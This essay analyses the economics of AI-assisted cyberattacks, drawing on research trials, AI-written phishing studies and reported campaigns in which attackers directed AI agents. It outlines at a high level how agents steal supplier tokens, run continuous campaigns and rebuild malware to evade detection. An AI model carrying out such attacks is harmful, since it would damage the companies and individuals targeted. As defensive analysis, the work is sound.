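*AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (Goldman, 2026) compares under $50 in model costs with close to $100,000 for human researchers doing the same work. The second figure is probably the total of the bug bounties for the original flaws, $92,300. These bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, reflect what a flaw is worth to the company, so they are a poor measure of the labour needed to find it. The total also includes $12,000 for the challenge that every model failed.

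The savings are smaller when compared by the hour. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* reports that two versions of its ARTEMIS agent cost $18.21 and $59 an hour to run and found similar numbers of flaws. The average American penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour for a 40-hour week. The cheaper version cost about 30% of that, while the more expensive one cost almost as much as a tester. ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the human testers did.

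Some cost estimates cover only a small part of an attack. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype in which a language model directs a ransomware attack. The paper puts the cost of a complete run at about $0.70, which covers only the model's tokens. A criminal using such a system would still need a way into each victim's network and a way to collect the ransom.

### The price of an attempt and the price of a success

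Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project run with Anthropic, tested whether agents could cover their own costs. In October 2025, they gave agents 2,849 recent smart contracts with no known flaws. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. The agents worked in a simulator, so nobody lost any money.

GPT-5 examined each contract once, at a total cost of $3,476, or an average of $1.22 per contract. It found two contracts it could steal from. Counting the failed attempts, each success cost an average of $1,738, more than 1,400 times as much as a single attempt.

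The two thefts would have brought in $3,694, an average of $1,847 each, for an average profit of $109 per theft. In the profit condition, *p* was about 0.07%, *V* was $1,847 and *c* was $1.22, so the average attempt gained about 8 cents. Without the larger theft, worth about $2,500, the agent would have lost more than $2,000.

Xiao and colleagues chose the contracts with inexpensive filters, which were a large part of what made the agent profitable. They started with 9.4 million contracts and kept those that met several conditions, such as recent trading and public source code. The last condition, at least $1,000 available on exchanges, cut the list from 23,500 to 2,849. Examining all 23,500 would have cost about $28,700 at the same rate, mostly for contracts with little to steal.

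Xiao and colleagues expect the cost of a successful exploit to fall sharply, because attackers could filter out more of the unpromising contracts and better models should find flaws that GPT-5 missed. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2%. But that figure covers only successful runs, and nearly all of the $3,476 was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing.

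The amount that attacks could steal has also grown. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an updated set of 12 smart-contract flaws that people had already exploited. In simulation, Claude Mythos Preview stole $35 million, and the takings of recent Claude models had been doubling every 0.7 months. These figures are revenue before costs. The researchers already knew that each contract had an exploitable flaw, so the test didn't include the cost of searching through contracts that had none. A few large thefts can also dominate such totals. In the original study, two flaws accounted for 92% of the value on the contracts that attackers had exploited most recently.

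Searches for flaws in ordinary software show the same difference between attempts and successes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. One of them, which cost under $50, found a serious flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The other runs also produced several dozen findings, so charging the whole $20,000 to this flaw would overstate its cost.

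### One person and 42 targets

For many attackers, the largest saving is in labour. Anthropic gives the example of GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who worked alone. In spring 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacktivist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of the 42 targets.

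A lead agent managed sub-agents that gathered information, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The hacktivist also used Claude to build a search engine for personal data, which combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks. It let people look up members and supporters of the targeted political movement by name.

If someone working by hand needed one week per target, 42 targets would take most of a year, and any work on a search engine would add to that. Anthropic says that even a year earlier, a campaign like this would have required many skilled operators. That claim is an experienced investigator's judgement. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours the hacktivist worked, so the actual saving is unknown. The agents' contribution is also hard to separate from the skill of the person directing them.

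The hacktivist wasn't trying to make money, so *V* here is the political value of the stolen data, and *m* is close to zero because publishing the data was enough. The labour an attack takes still matters to such an attacker, because someone with no staff and no income from the attacks has limited time for them. Agents may therefore increase politically motivated attacks even where using agents wouldn't earn a criminal more money.

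### Repeating an attack that worked

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. He saved labour by reusing a method that worked, with small changes for each company.

If a method costs $6,000 to develop and $20 to adapt to each company, attacking one company costs $6,020, while attacking thirty costs an average of $220 each. Criminals have always reused their methods, but a person used to have to adapt them to each target. When an agent can do this, attackers can use a method that works on only one kind of system against many companies, much as they send phishing emails, at least until the companies fix the weakness.

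Repeating an attack doesn't help if its goal is out of reach. The attacker in this campaign spent little on each company, but none of his attempts got him the unreleased Claude model he wanted. The failed attempts could still have cost the companies money, since each company may have had to investigate.

### Attacks at someone else's expense

Attackers don't always pay for their own computing. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen access to AI accounts. Anthropic also describes how affiliates of ShinyHunters, the data-theft and extortion group, used one victim's AI access for about three weeks to attack other organisations. GTG-50020's system switched automatically to a victim's AI access after obtaining it. In all these cases the access belonged to Anthropic's customers, and the attackers hadn't broken into Anthropic itself.

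Stolen access brings the computing part of *c* in the profit condition close to zero, because the account's owner pays for the computing. The activity also appears under the owner's name, so the owner may come under suspicion.

Stolen AI access saves little on a small attack, since someone who spends $5 on an attempt can usually afford it. The saving matters more in large searches like the one for flaws in OpenBSD, where most runs fail and the bill can reach thousands of dollars. Anthropic notes that stolen access has a resale value, so an attacker who uses it gives up the money from selling it. The owner or the AI company may also cut off the access in the middle of an attack.

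### Do marginal targets become viable?

Anthropic argues that agents reduce the skill and labour needed for a campaign while leaving the potential payoffs largely unchanged, so targets that were barely or not quite worth attacking become viable. Goldman goes further, writing that criminals no longer need to choose their targets carefully because every exposed system becomes worth testing.

If *V*, *m* and *p* stay the same, a lower *c* must make some new targets worthwhile. The number depends on the costs that agents don't reduce and on what happens when other criminals have the same agents.

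The payoffs may also rise. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from Enron, the collapsed American energy company. The search cost $60 to $100, while a conventional tool cost $1.50, but it found about twice as many passwords. They calculated that the extra cost was justified if each password was worth more than 40 cents. A model also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a blackmailer could use. *Ransomware 3.0* predicts that more personal threats will persuade more victims to pay. Neither study tested whether anyone would pay, so it is still safer to assume that payoffs won't change.

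#### Turning access into money

The difficulty of collecting stolen money seriously limits some crimes. Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, who receive stolen money and send it on in a form the bank can't recover. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the number of available mules, not stolen passwords, limits how much thieves can take. An agent that steals ten times as many bank passwords doesn't raise that limit.

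Reaching many people doesn't guarantee a large income. According to Herley, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its operators $2.7 million.

His analysis is over a decade old, and CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* notes that cryptocurrency has since made it easier to collect money from victims. An extortionist who demands Bitcoin doesn't need a mule to receive the ransom. With smart contracts, the theft itself delivers cryptocurrency, and no bank employee has to approve the transfer. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, Schneier calls this a weakness of the technology because he considers a human process a security feature. The smart-contract study is therefore a poor guide to what an agent could earn from a bakery's customer list.

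Extortion has a different limit, the time it takes to negotiate with each victim. Suppose a small gang can negotiate with ten victims a month. If agents let it break into 100 companies a month instead of ten, it can still negotiate with only ten, and it will probably choose those that can pay the most. Cheaper break-ins would then lead the gang to richer victims. Small companies would become worthwhile only if the gang also automated the negotiations or sold its access to the remaining companies.

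#### Competition and the risk of arrest

An attack that becomes cheap for one criminal also becomes cheap for his rivals. Herley notes that attackers who go after the same victims reduce each other's returns. In the earlier example, an agent made an average profit of $15 per attempt on a $2,000 victim. If four criminals with equal chances compete for that victim and only one can collect, each one's chance falls from 1% to 0.25%. Each then takes in $5 per attempt on average, which only covers the $5 cost of the attempt.

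Something similar happened to the two contracts in the smart-contract study. Four days after the agents found the flaw in one, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A well-meaning hacker recovered the money at risk from the other contract and returned it to its owners before the researchers could arrange a rescue. An agent would earn its simulated profit only if it reached the money before anyone else did.

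Even if competition keeps attackers' incomes from growing, victims may be no safer, because criminals may keep attacking until the average attempt barely pays. By then, they may have reached many more companies than before.

The risk of arrest adds to the cost of every attempt. In a hypothetical case where each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to arrest, and a criminal would pay $500,000 to avoid prison, the risk adds $5 to the cost of each attempt. That doubles the cost of an agent-run attack that would otherwise cost $5. The chance of being arrested at least once rises to about 10% after 10,000 attempts. The real risk may be much lower for someone who attacks companies abroad. CivAI notes that most police forces don't pursue cases whose victims are overseas.

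Goldman's stronger claim therefore doesn't follow from the low test prices. An attacker still has reason to look for victims who are easy to breach and able to pay. Anthropic's narrower claim is more convincing, particularly for extortion, where the criminal can collect the money directly. The hacker behind the September 2026 attack on more than 1,200 websites evidently thought such a broad attack was worth trying, but the roughly 100 breaches aren't evidence that he made a profit.

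### Who bears the losses

A victim can lose far more than the attacker gains. If the kitchen company pays a $2,000 ransom but has to close for a week and hire specialists to restore its systems, its total loss might be $40,000. The attacker receives only the $2,000, so an attack that earns little profit can still ruin the company.

These other costs can be large. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, gives the example of Equifax, a consumer credit company that lost data in a breach. The breach cost Equifax $221.5 million in the short term. Legal settlements came to between $575 million and $700 million, and a court ordered at least another $1 billion in security improvements. Ransoms are usually smaller. The fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid $4.4 million in 2021, and the casino operator Caesars paid $15 million in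 2023.

Large companies lose more money, but they can absorb the loss more easily. CivAI reports that breaches cost the retailers Target $105 million and Home Depot $28 million, less than 0.1% of revenue in each case. A much smaller bill could use up a year of the kitchen company's profit. Even a failed attack can take up its time or money, since somebody has to check the alerts.

Surnow expects the heaviest losses to fall on small firms and on firms outside the United States. These firms have less money for security and may lack access to the AI models that are best at finding flaws. In the first two months after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, only about fifty organisations could use it. Anthropic later extended access to about 200, still mostly large multinationals. If small firms remain easier to break into and agents make attempts cheaper, criminals could find more of them worth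 attacking even though each one pays little. Wider access to defensive models could make this forecast less likely to come true.

Companies can pass some of their losses on to customers through higher prices or to employees through job cuts. People whose data is stolen also bear losses that no company pays for. The hacktivist's search engine contained national health identifiers and records from breaches of the justice system, and the people listed in it had no say in how well organisations protected their data.

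## Phishing and stolen credentials at scale

An attacker can often get into a company by tricking employees into giving up access or by reusing their leaked passwords. Criminals did both on a huge scale long before AI agents existed, but with phishing they had to choose between reaching many people and convincing a few.

Mass phishing sends everyone the same message. It costs almost nothing per person, and most people ignore it. Spear phishing uses a message written for one person, based on research into their work and contacts. It is much more effective but takes far longer. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches. The 66% figure looks high next to Mandiant's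 2025 investigations, where only 6% of intrusions began with email phishing.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would make this trade-off "less acute", because AI systems can often do a task more cheaply than a person and repeat it many times with more computing power. Spear phishing required skilled people to choose valuable targets, research their contacts and write a plausible message. If AI did part of that work, more criminals could afford it, and existing attackers could target many more people. Attackers could also be less selective about their victims and might not need to speak their language.

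### What the trials found

Nearly seven years later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested the prediction on people. They built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile, and drafted and sent an email. They randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups and counted how many clicked the link.

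| Type of email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI without human help | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

Researching and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes, so one person could reach about 14 people in an eight-hour day. The tool did the same work for about four cents per email.

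The trial was small, and the models it used are now old. With about 25 people in each group, the 54% click rate is consistent with a true rate of about 35% to 70%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. The volunteers had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which helped the tool find the right person.

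Click rates also depend heavily on who receives the emails. Heiding later worked with Reuters to test AI-written emails on 108 older Americans, and about 11% clicked, according to Carrier Management (2025).

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger trial with 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its security training. Their system started with only a person's work email address, searched the web, wrote a profile and composed an email. Of the recipients, 10.0% clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails, whether a person or an AI had written them. But when a researcher with phishing expertise spent seven minutes on each of 100 employees, 24.2% of those who received the emails clicked.

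The AI did much worse than a skilled person in this trial, likely in part because Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that ran on their own computers. They had warned the employees to expect a phishing exercise, which probably lowered all the click rates.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this is probably too high. The AI could write personalised emails only to employees with some public information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. The gap is smaller among employees with similar amounts of public information:

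| Public information about the employee | Personalised by AI | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Some | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not tested | 3.2% | 4.0% |

On average across the first three rows, personalised emails got about 1.5 times as many clicks as generic AI emails and about twice as many as the generic human-written one. These ratios are rough because each figure for generic emails in those rows comes from only about 100 people.

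Employees who had the most public information about them were the least likely to click on a personalised email. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift from them, which made the emails less specific. Collecting more data about someone didn't necessarily make an email more convincing.

Even so, the AI emails cost much less per click. At $60 an hour, roughly what an American penetration tester earns, a handwritten email that takes seven minutes costs $7, or about $29 per click. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. Personalising 100 emails with AI would cost $3 and get perhaps four to six more clicks than sending 100 generic ones.

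An AI could write phishing emails to all forty people at a kitchen company for $1.20. Writing them himself would take an attacker nearly five hours, and few criminals would have bothered. An attacker who wants to fool one particular person may still do better by writing the email himself.

Both trials measured clicks. Some people who click will become suspicious before they give anything away, so the share of successful attacks would be lower than the click rate.

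### The EvilTokens campaign

Criminals were sending individually varied emails at scale by early 2026. The security company Huntress saw the first case of one campaign on 19 February, two more on 24 February and a surge from 2 March. By 20 March, it had found more than 340 victim organisations, including law firms and construction companies, in five countries.

The attackers were still compromising more than 50 accounts a day at that point, according to CyberScoop's *An AI-powered phishing campaign has compromised hundreds of organizations*. Huntress thought there could be thousands of victims in total, since it mainly sees attacks on its own customers.

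The emails led victims to approve a sign-in on Microsoft's real login page, which gave the attackers an access token. A token is a digital pass that a service issues after a login so the user doesn't have to keep entering a password. These tokens could work for up to 90 days, even if the victim changed her password.

Huntress found no two identical emails in its initial analysis and inferred that the attackers were using AI or some other automation, though it had not seen an AI system write the emails. Three days later, it traced the campaign to EvilTokens, a subscription service for phishing that had started advertising publicly on 16 February. The service offered AI features for tailoring emails and for searching stolen mailboxes for messages useful in fraud. It also had a 24-hour support team.

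The discovery strengthens Huntress's inference, although a criminal's advertisement doesn't show how well a product works. Microsoft also linked a campaign of this kind to EvilTokens and said the campaign used AI-driven infrastructure and end-to-end automation.

The known harm was limited, despite the number of victims. Huntress told CyberScoop that it had stopped the attackers from doing anything further with its customers' accounts, but what happened at other organisations is unknown.

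*Phishing enters automation era* (Axios, 2026) reports that Huntress also saw a 1,380% increase in this type of phishing between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. The figure covers only one company's observations of one type of phishing.

Subscription services may explain as much of the rise as AI does. Kyle Hanslovan, Huntress's chief executive, told Axios that customers of these services no longer need to be systems engineers. A service that supplied the same infrastructure but used ordinary form letters would still save its customers most of the technical work.

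### Why credential stuffing works

Credential stuffing doesn't require an attacker to persuade anyone. Typically only 0.1 to 2% of attempts succeed, according to Security Boulevard (2026), but even at 0.1%, a list of 100 million passwords would give an attacker access to 100,000 accounts.

Password reuse is very common. *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing* (Langlois, 2025), an article for the telecommunications company Verizon, reports that only 49% of a typical user's passwords were distinct. The data came from computers infected with password-stealing software, and the owners of those computers may be less careful than most people.

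Low odds can also add up within one company. Suppose an attacker has one leaked password for each of the kitchen company's forty employees. If each password has a 0.1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is about 4%. If each has a 2% chance, that chance rises to about 55%.

Ordinary scripts are already good at credential stuffing, which means trying stolen passwords on other sites. The internet company Akamai (2018) counted more than 30 billion malicious login attempts in the eight months to June 2018, years before criminals had AI agents. Bots make 95% of the login attempts that use leaked passwords, according to Cloudflare's *Password reuse is rampant*. In the company login records that Langlois studied, credential stuffing accounted for 19% of all attempts on a typical day.

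Using a language model for every login attempt would only add to the cost. At one cent each, 100 million attempts would cost $1 million, or $10 per compromised account if 0.1% succeeded. An attacker does better to have a script try the passwords and use an agent only on the accounts where one works.

Sending email doesn't need an agent either. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Ordinary software can send messages at that rate. An agent is more useful for tasks where the next step depends on what it reads:

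| Task | What an ordinary script can do | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sending emails in bulk | All of it | Very little |
| Trying leaked passwords | Nearly all of it | Help when something unexpected happens |
| Personalising an email | Fill in a name and job title | Use what it has learned about the person |
| Searching a mailbox | Find particular words | Recognise useful messages that don't contain them |
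| Exploring an unfamiliar account | Follow rules written for systems its author knows | Work out what the account can reach and choose where to go next |

### After the login

Suppose a script discovers that a sales manager's old travel-site password still opens her work account. It records a success and tries the next password on its list. Her account can't access the server with the customer records, but a colleague once emailed her the login for a system that can. To reach the records, someone has to read her messages and understand what that login is for.

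No criminal gang could read everything in 100,000 stolen accounts. It might sell most of them cheaply and look closely only at those whose owners are obviously valuable. An agent can examine many more, but at $1 per account, examining all of them would still cost $100,000. This is profitable only if the accounts bring in more than $1 each on average, so the attacker still has a reason to sort them first.

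Figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches suggest that attackers often break in another way and then use credentials to get further. They got in with stolen credentials in 13% of breaches, compared with 31% for software flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. The share for credentials was 22% the year before, but Descope (2026), a company that sells login software, points out that part of the fall comes from a new way of classifying breaches, and that the old method would have given 16%. Attackers misused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share in which they used them to get in.

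An agent can speed up this later work considerably. Anthropic describes an intrusion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates that began with a software developer's stolen token. About three hours later, the attackers had full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems. Login protections such as passkeys make a stolen password less useful, but they may not stop an attacker with a stolen token, which can represent a login that has already happened.

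### Thousands of credentials in six hours

In September 2026, Google reported on a campaign in which agents did much of the work of collecting credentials. Investigators at Mandiant traced the campaign to an attacker who was probably after money. He broke into one organisation's cloud systems. From there, he used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to assemble a group of agents, which compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

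SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes agents that fixed technical problems without an operator. Their traffic came from the first victim's network addresses, so it looked legitimate. The credentials belonged to third parties, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), which means the first victim served mainly as a base for attacking others.

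The six hours began after the first break-in and included planning, building and running the system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Some preparation may have come earlier, since SiliconANGLE describes the agents' instructions for scanning and collecting credentials as "preconfigured".

A finished script might have collected the credentials just as quickly. The agent more likely saved time in writing, adapting and fixing the software, which could take a programmer days. Nobody has published a comparison with a human team on the same task, so it is unknown how much time was saved.

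The published accounts also don't include the number of stolen credentials that led to further break-ins, but the thefts gave attackers many possible ways into other organisations. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, was most worried about the speed, and expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

### From one supplier to its customers

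Anthropic's account of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, which it tracks as GTG-50014, shows the risk when a stolen credential belongs to a supplier. Many companies rent software that runs on the supplier's computers and holds their data. The supplier may also store tokens that let its software connect to customers' other systems.

An attack can then spread in this way:

1. The attacker gets a credential that belongs to someone at the supplier.
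2. An agent works out what it opens and uses it to gain wider access.
3. The agent finds the databases that hold customers' information and copies them.
4. The attacker looks through the stolen material for tokens that open the customers' own systems.
5. Each working token gives him a new starting point, and the process can begin again at another company.

The kitchen company might rent its ordering system from such a supplier. Even if its staff recognised every phishing email and never reused a password, the company could still lose its customer records if an intruder got past someone else's login.

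One affiliate in the group appeared to specialise in these attacks. After breaking into a software supplier, the attackers stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied a store of login sessions containing more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations. Agents did nearly all the work in this theft, which took 34 hours.

That is about one set of tokens a minute. The attackers took the sets from a shared store, about 50 per organisation on average, so they didn't have to break into a new system for each one. The count measures how much access they might have gained, since some tokens may have expired or given access to very little.

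A script can also easily copy such a store once somebody has found it and understood what it contains. Finding it in an unfamiliar system is harder. Since the operators often didn't understand these systems, the agents probably supplied much of the knowledge as well as the labour.

In another theft, an attacker got into a different software supplier and took data from thousands of its customers. Claude helped him understand how the supplier's systems handled logins and built tools to copy data across many customers' accounts. At a third company, only hours passed between first access and bulk data theft.

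The affiliates' other victims included an airline, where they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company into paying. They also claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, though Anthropic reports this only as the attackers' claim.

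Suppliers are attractive targets because one successful attack can produce many victims. The more customers a supplier has, the more a successful attack is worth, while the cost of breaking in may hardly change. Attackers can also use those customers to pressure the supplier. According to Anthropic, they often threaten to leak or sell the customers' data along with the supplier's own.

A small company can therefore be at substantial risk even if nobody targets it directly. If the kitchen company rents 20 online services, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 18%. The real odds are unknown and vary between suppliers. According to eSecurity Planet, third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, though that figure includes breaches with no AI involvement.

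## Campaigns that do not stop

An attack can continue indefinitely when every stolen token can open another company's systems, but the people running it still have to sleep. Someone who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128. A script could keep testing passwords during those hours, but work that needed judgement had to wait.

In a continuous campaign, an agent carries on that work between the operators' sessions, using the results of each round to plan the next and trying again after a failure. Suppose an agent checks the kitchen company once a week. In March it tries to get in through the outdated server and fails because someone has updated it. The agent records the failure and the name of the company's remote-login software. In May the maker of that software announces a flaw, and the agent tries again the same night, though the attacker may not have thought about the company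 since the winter.

### Botnets, spies and fast intrusions

A botnet also works day and night, but it doesn't learn anything about its targets. Its machines can fail to log in to the kitchen company a million times and then try again in exactly the same way. To change the attack, the person controlling the botnet has to send new instructions.

Long espionage operations adapt. Hutchins and colleagues wrote about groups that adjusted after each failure. But people had to prepare each attempt, so the pace depended on how many people a group had and what else those people were doing.

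A fast intrusion can adapt with little human help, as in the ten-hour attack that Unit 42 investigated, but it ends once the attacker has achieved their goal. A continuous campaign may contain many such intrusions.

| Type of attack | Continues while people are away | Uses results to choose the next step | Changes its approach after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | Yes | Only by fixed rules | Only by fixed rules |
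| Long espionage operation run by staff | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, when staff have time |
| One fast intrusion by an agent | Yes, for hours | Yes | Yes, until the intrusion ends |
| Continuous campaign | Yes, for weeks or months | Yes | Yes |

Repeated attempts can turn a small chance into a large one. If each monthly attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 22% after a year and 52% after three years. This assumes the attempts are independent. Repeating the same attack on an unchanged network would add almost nothing. But companies install new software, hire new people and miss updates, and an agent with good notes can identify which of these changes matter.

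### What keeps a campaign going

An agent needs stored notes for a continuous campaign, as it does for a single intrusion. Over several months, those notes also have to record which targets it has tried, what failed and when.

It also needs something to start the work. Ordinary software can start an agent at a set time or after a particular event. For exploit_agent, that event was the release of a security update. The agent doesn't have to run constantly, since an hour every night may be enough to check whether anything has changed.

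Finally, the system needs a way to detect and restart parts that have stopped. Businesses do this for their websites, usually with simple programs that check whether a server responds. An agent can sometimes also work out why a part failed. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* describes attackers' systems that troubleshoot failures and manage the flow of work, though still under human direction. Restarting does not help if a part runs normally but produces nonsense.

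### GTG-20006 and the watch on its own tools

The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 used agents to keep its operations running. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, also known as Cozy Bear. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Microsoft had linked one of the group's operations, which reached travellers through hotel Wi-Fi, to a part of Midnight Blizzard, which supports Anthropic's attribution for at least that operation.

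Anthropic found more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance, though CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20.

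The confirmed thefts were still extensive. The group took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, which revealed the manufacturer's suppliers and an unannounced product. In North Africa, it took registry data on more than half a million companies along with the national identity records.

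The campaign wasn't fully continuous, because people chose these targets, but its upkeep was closer to continuous. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access, and agents watched for successful phishing emails. Other agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malicious software. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the software, and they were supposed to keep trying until no product flagged it.

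### What each new detection costs

Spies have long built their own tools and used them until defenders learned to recognise them. The spies then had to build new ones, which took money and, often more importantly, time.

In a simple model, a tool works for *D* days before defenders detect it, and the attacker takes *R* days to rebuild it. Without a spare, he has a working tool for *D* / (*D* + *R*) of the time. The figures in the table are invented.

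| Days until detection | Working tool if rebuilding takes 10 days | Working tool if rebuilding takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% of the time | 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 83% |
| 1 | 9% | 50% |

If an attacker takes ten days to rebuild a detected tool and defenders detect each new version after five days, he is out of action two thirds of the time. If rebuilding takes one day, the same detection speed stops him only a sixth of the time. To get back to two thirds, defenders would have to detect each version in half a day. This is what Anthropic means when it writes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". Rebuilding now takes the attacker little effort, while defenders still have to find each version, write a new detection and distribute it.

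Anthropic says that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them. It describes what the agents were designed to do and confirms that the group modified and redeployed tools that security products had flagged. But it doesn't report how long a rebuild took, how many rebuilds there were or how long the new versions lasted. Anthropic's caution is therefore justified, and without those figures nobody can tell which column of the table GTG-20006 belongs in.

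The agents could also respond only to detections they knew about. If a defender recognises a tool and quietly watches it, the agents have no reason to rebuild it. Rebuilding a tool also doesn't restore access to a machine that defenders have already cleaned. Anthropic limits its claim to static detections, which look for fixed features of a known tool. A rebuilt tool may evade these, but defenders could still notice suspicious behaviour, such as copying an entire mailbox at 3 a.m.

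### GTG-10007 and the work between sessions

The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 came closer to a continuous campaign in its search for targets. Its agents looked for systems exposed to the internet and checked them against known flaws. Anthropic reports that the findings from each round went into a stored record and expanded the target list for the next. The group used this process against foreign government and diplomatic bodies and more than a dozen Chinese companies.

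It also had agents look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. The agents tested their ideas on copies of the products in the group's own lab and revised them after failures. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. An agent's finding may turn out to be harmless or wrong, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product of the kind companies install to detect intruders.

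According to Anthropic, the two Chinese undergraduates whom CyberScoop credits with this research were among several operators, and one of them had already interned at a security company. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what complete beginners can do than CyberScoop's account suggests.

The group's thirteen scheduled agents collected public web pages and social media profiles. Another part of the system summarised and scored what they found, then delivered digests to a website for the operators. This was the most continuous part of the operation and also the least like a cyberattack, since most of the material was public.

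The group had roughly fifty targets, and Anthropic describes three successful intrusions. The operators took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. They reached a retailer's internal systems and showed that they could change them. They also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

The operators did intrusion work by hand only against victims inside China, so the theft from the Southeast Asian agency may have involved little manual work, though Anthropic doesn't say so directly. At least some of the other intrusions began with automated results, which a person then followed up by hand. The search for targets and flaws ran while the operators were away and left them results to work on when they came back.

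Other attackers have kept systems running for weeks. Google found one using a modified version of PentAGI, a publicly available framework for security-testing agents, to scan organisations across Asia. Riley reports that the scanning ran from late August to early October 2026. That is long enough to show endurance, but a system that only scanned would not meet the other conditions for a continuous campaign.

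### Bans and computing bills

An AI company can interrupt a campaign by banning the accounts behind it. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigations to find the 832 accounts in its study of malicious cyber activity, then used the results to better detect high-risk users. It also banned GTG-10007's accounts and began monitoring for related activity. GTG-20006's agents could rebuild a tool after an antivirus product recognised it, but not with Claude once Anthropic had cut them off.

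The effect of a ban depends on what the attacker can switch to. The formula for rebuilt tools also applies here, so a campaign that runs for 30 days before each ban and takes two days to recover is active about 94% of the time. Riley notes that exploit_agent used several leading models as well as models on the operators' own hardware, so losing one account would not necessarily have stopped it. Attackers can also buy stolen access from resellers, who replace each account as it runs out. A ban doesn't erase records that attackers keep on their own servers. A ban probably does the most damage to a group that depends on one model and has to rebuild its system for another.

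Running the cheaper version of ARTEMIS without a break for a year would cost about $160,000 at its hourly rate, more than the average American penetration tester earns. The agent would work about four times as many hours as the tester, but that helps only an attacker who has enough useful work for it. Running it for one hour a day would cost about $6,600 a year. A sensible attacker therefore keeps most agents idle until something happens.

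Attackers with stolen access can avoid the bill for a while, as the hacktivist who attacked European political organisations did. IT Brief Australia describes another intrusion in which the attacker enabled AI services in a victim's cloud account and tried to raise its limit on graphics hardware to keep his own AI work running. This suggests computing was scarce enough for him to risk the victim noticing the request or the next invoice. Google says it disabled accounts and other resources to disrupt several of the campaigns it described.

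### Errors and exposure

Records also go out of date. Suppose 2% of the correct entries in an agent's notes become wrong each week, because employees change their passwords or the agent misreads a result. If nothing corrects them, about 41% are wrong after six months. The agent may then waste most of a night on accounts that no longer exist, or ignore a server because of an old note that someone has fixed it.

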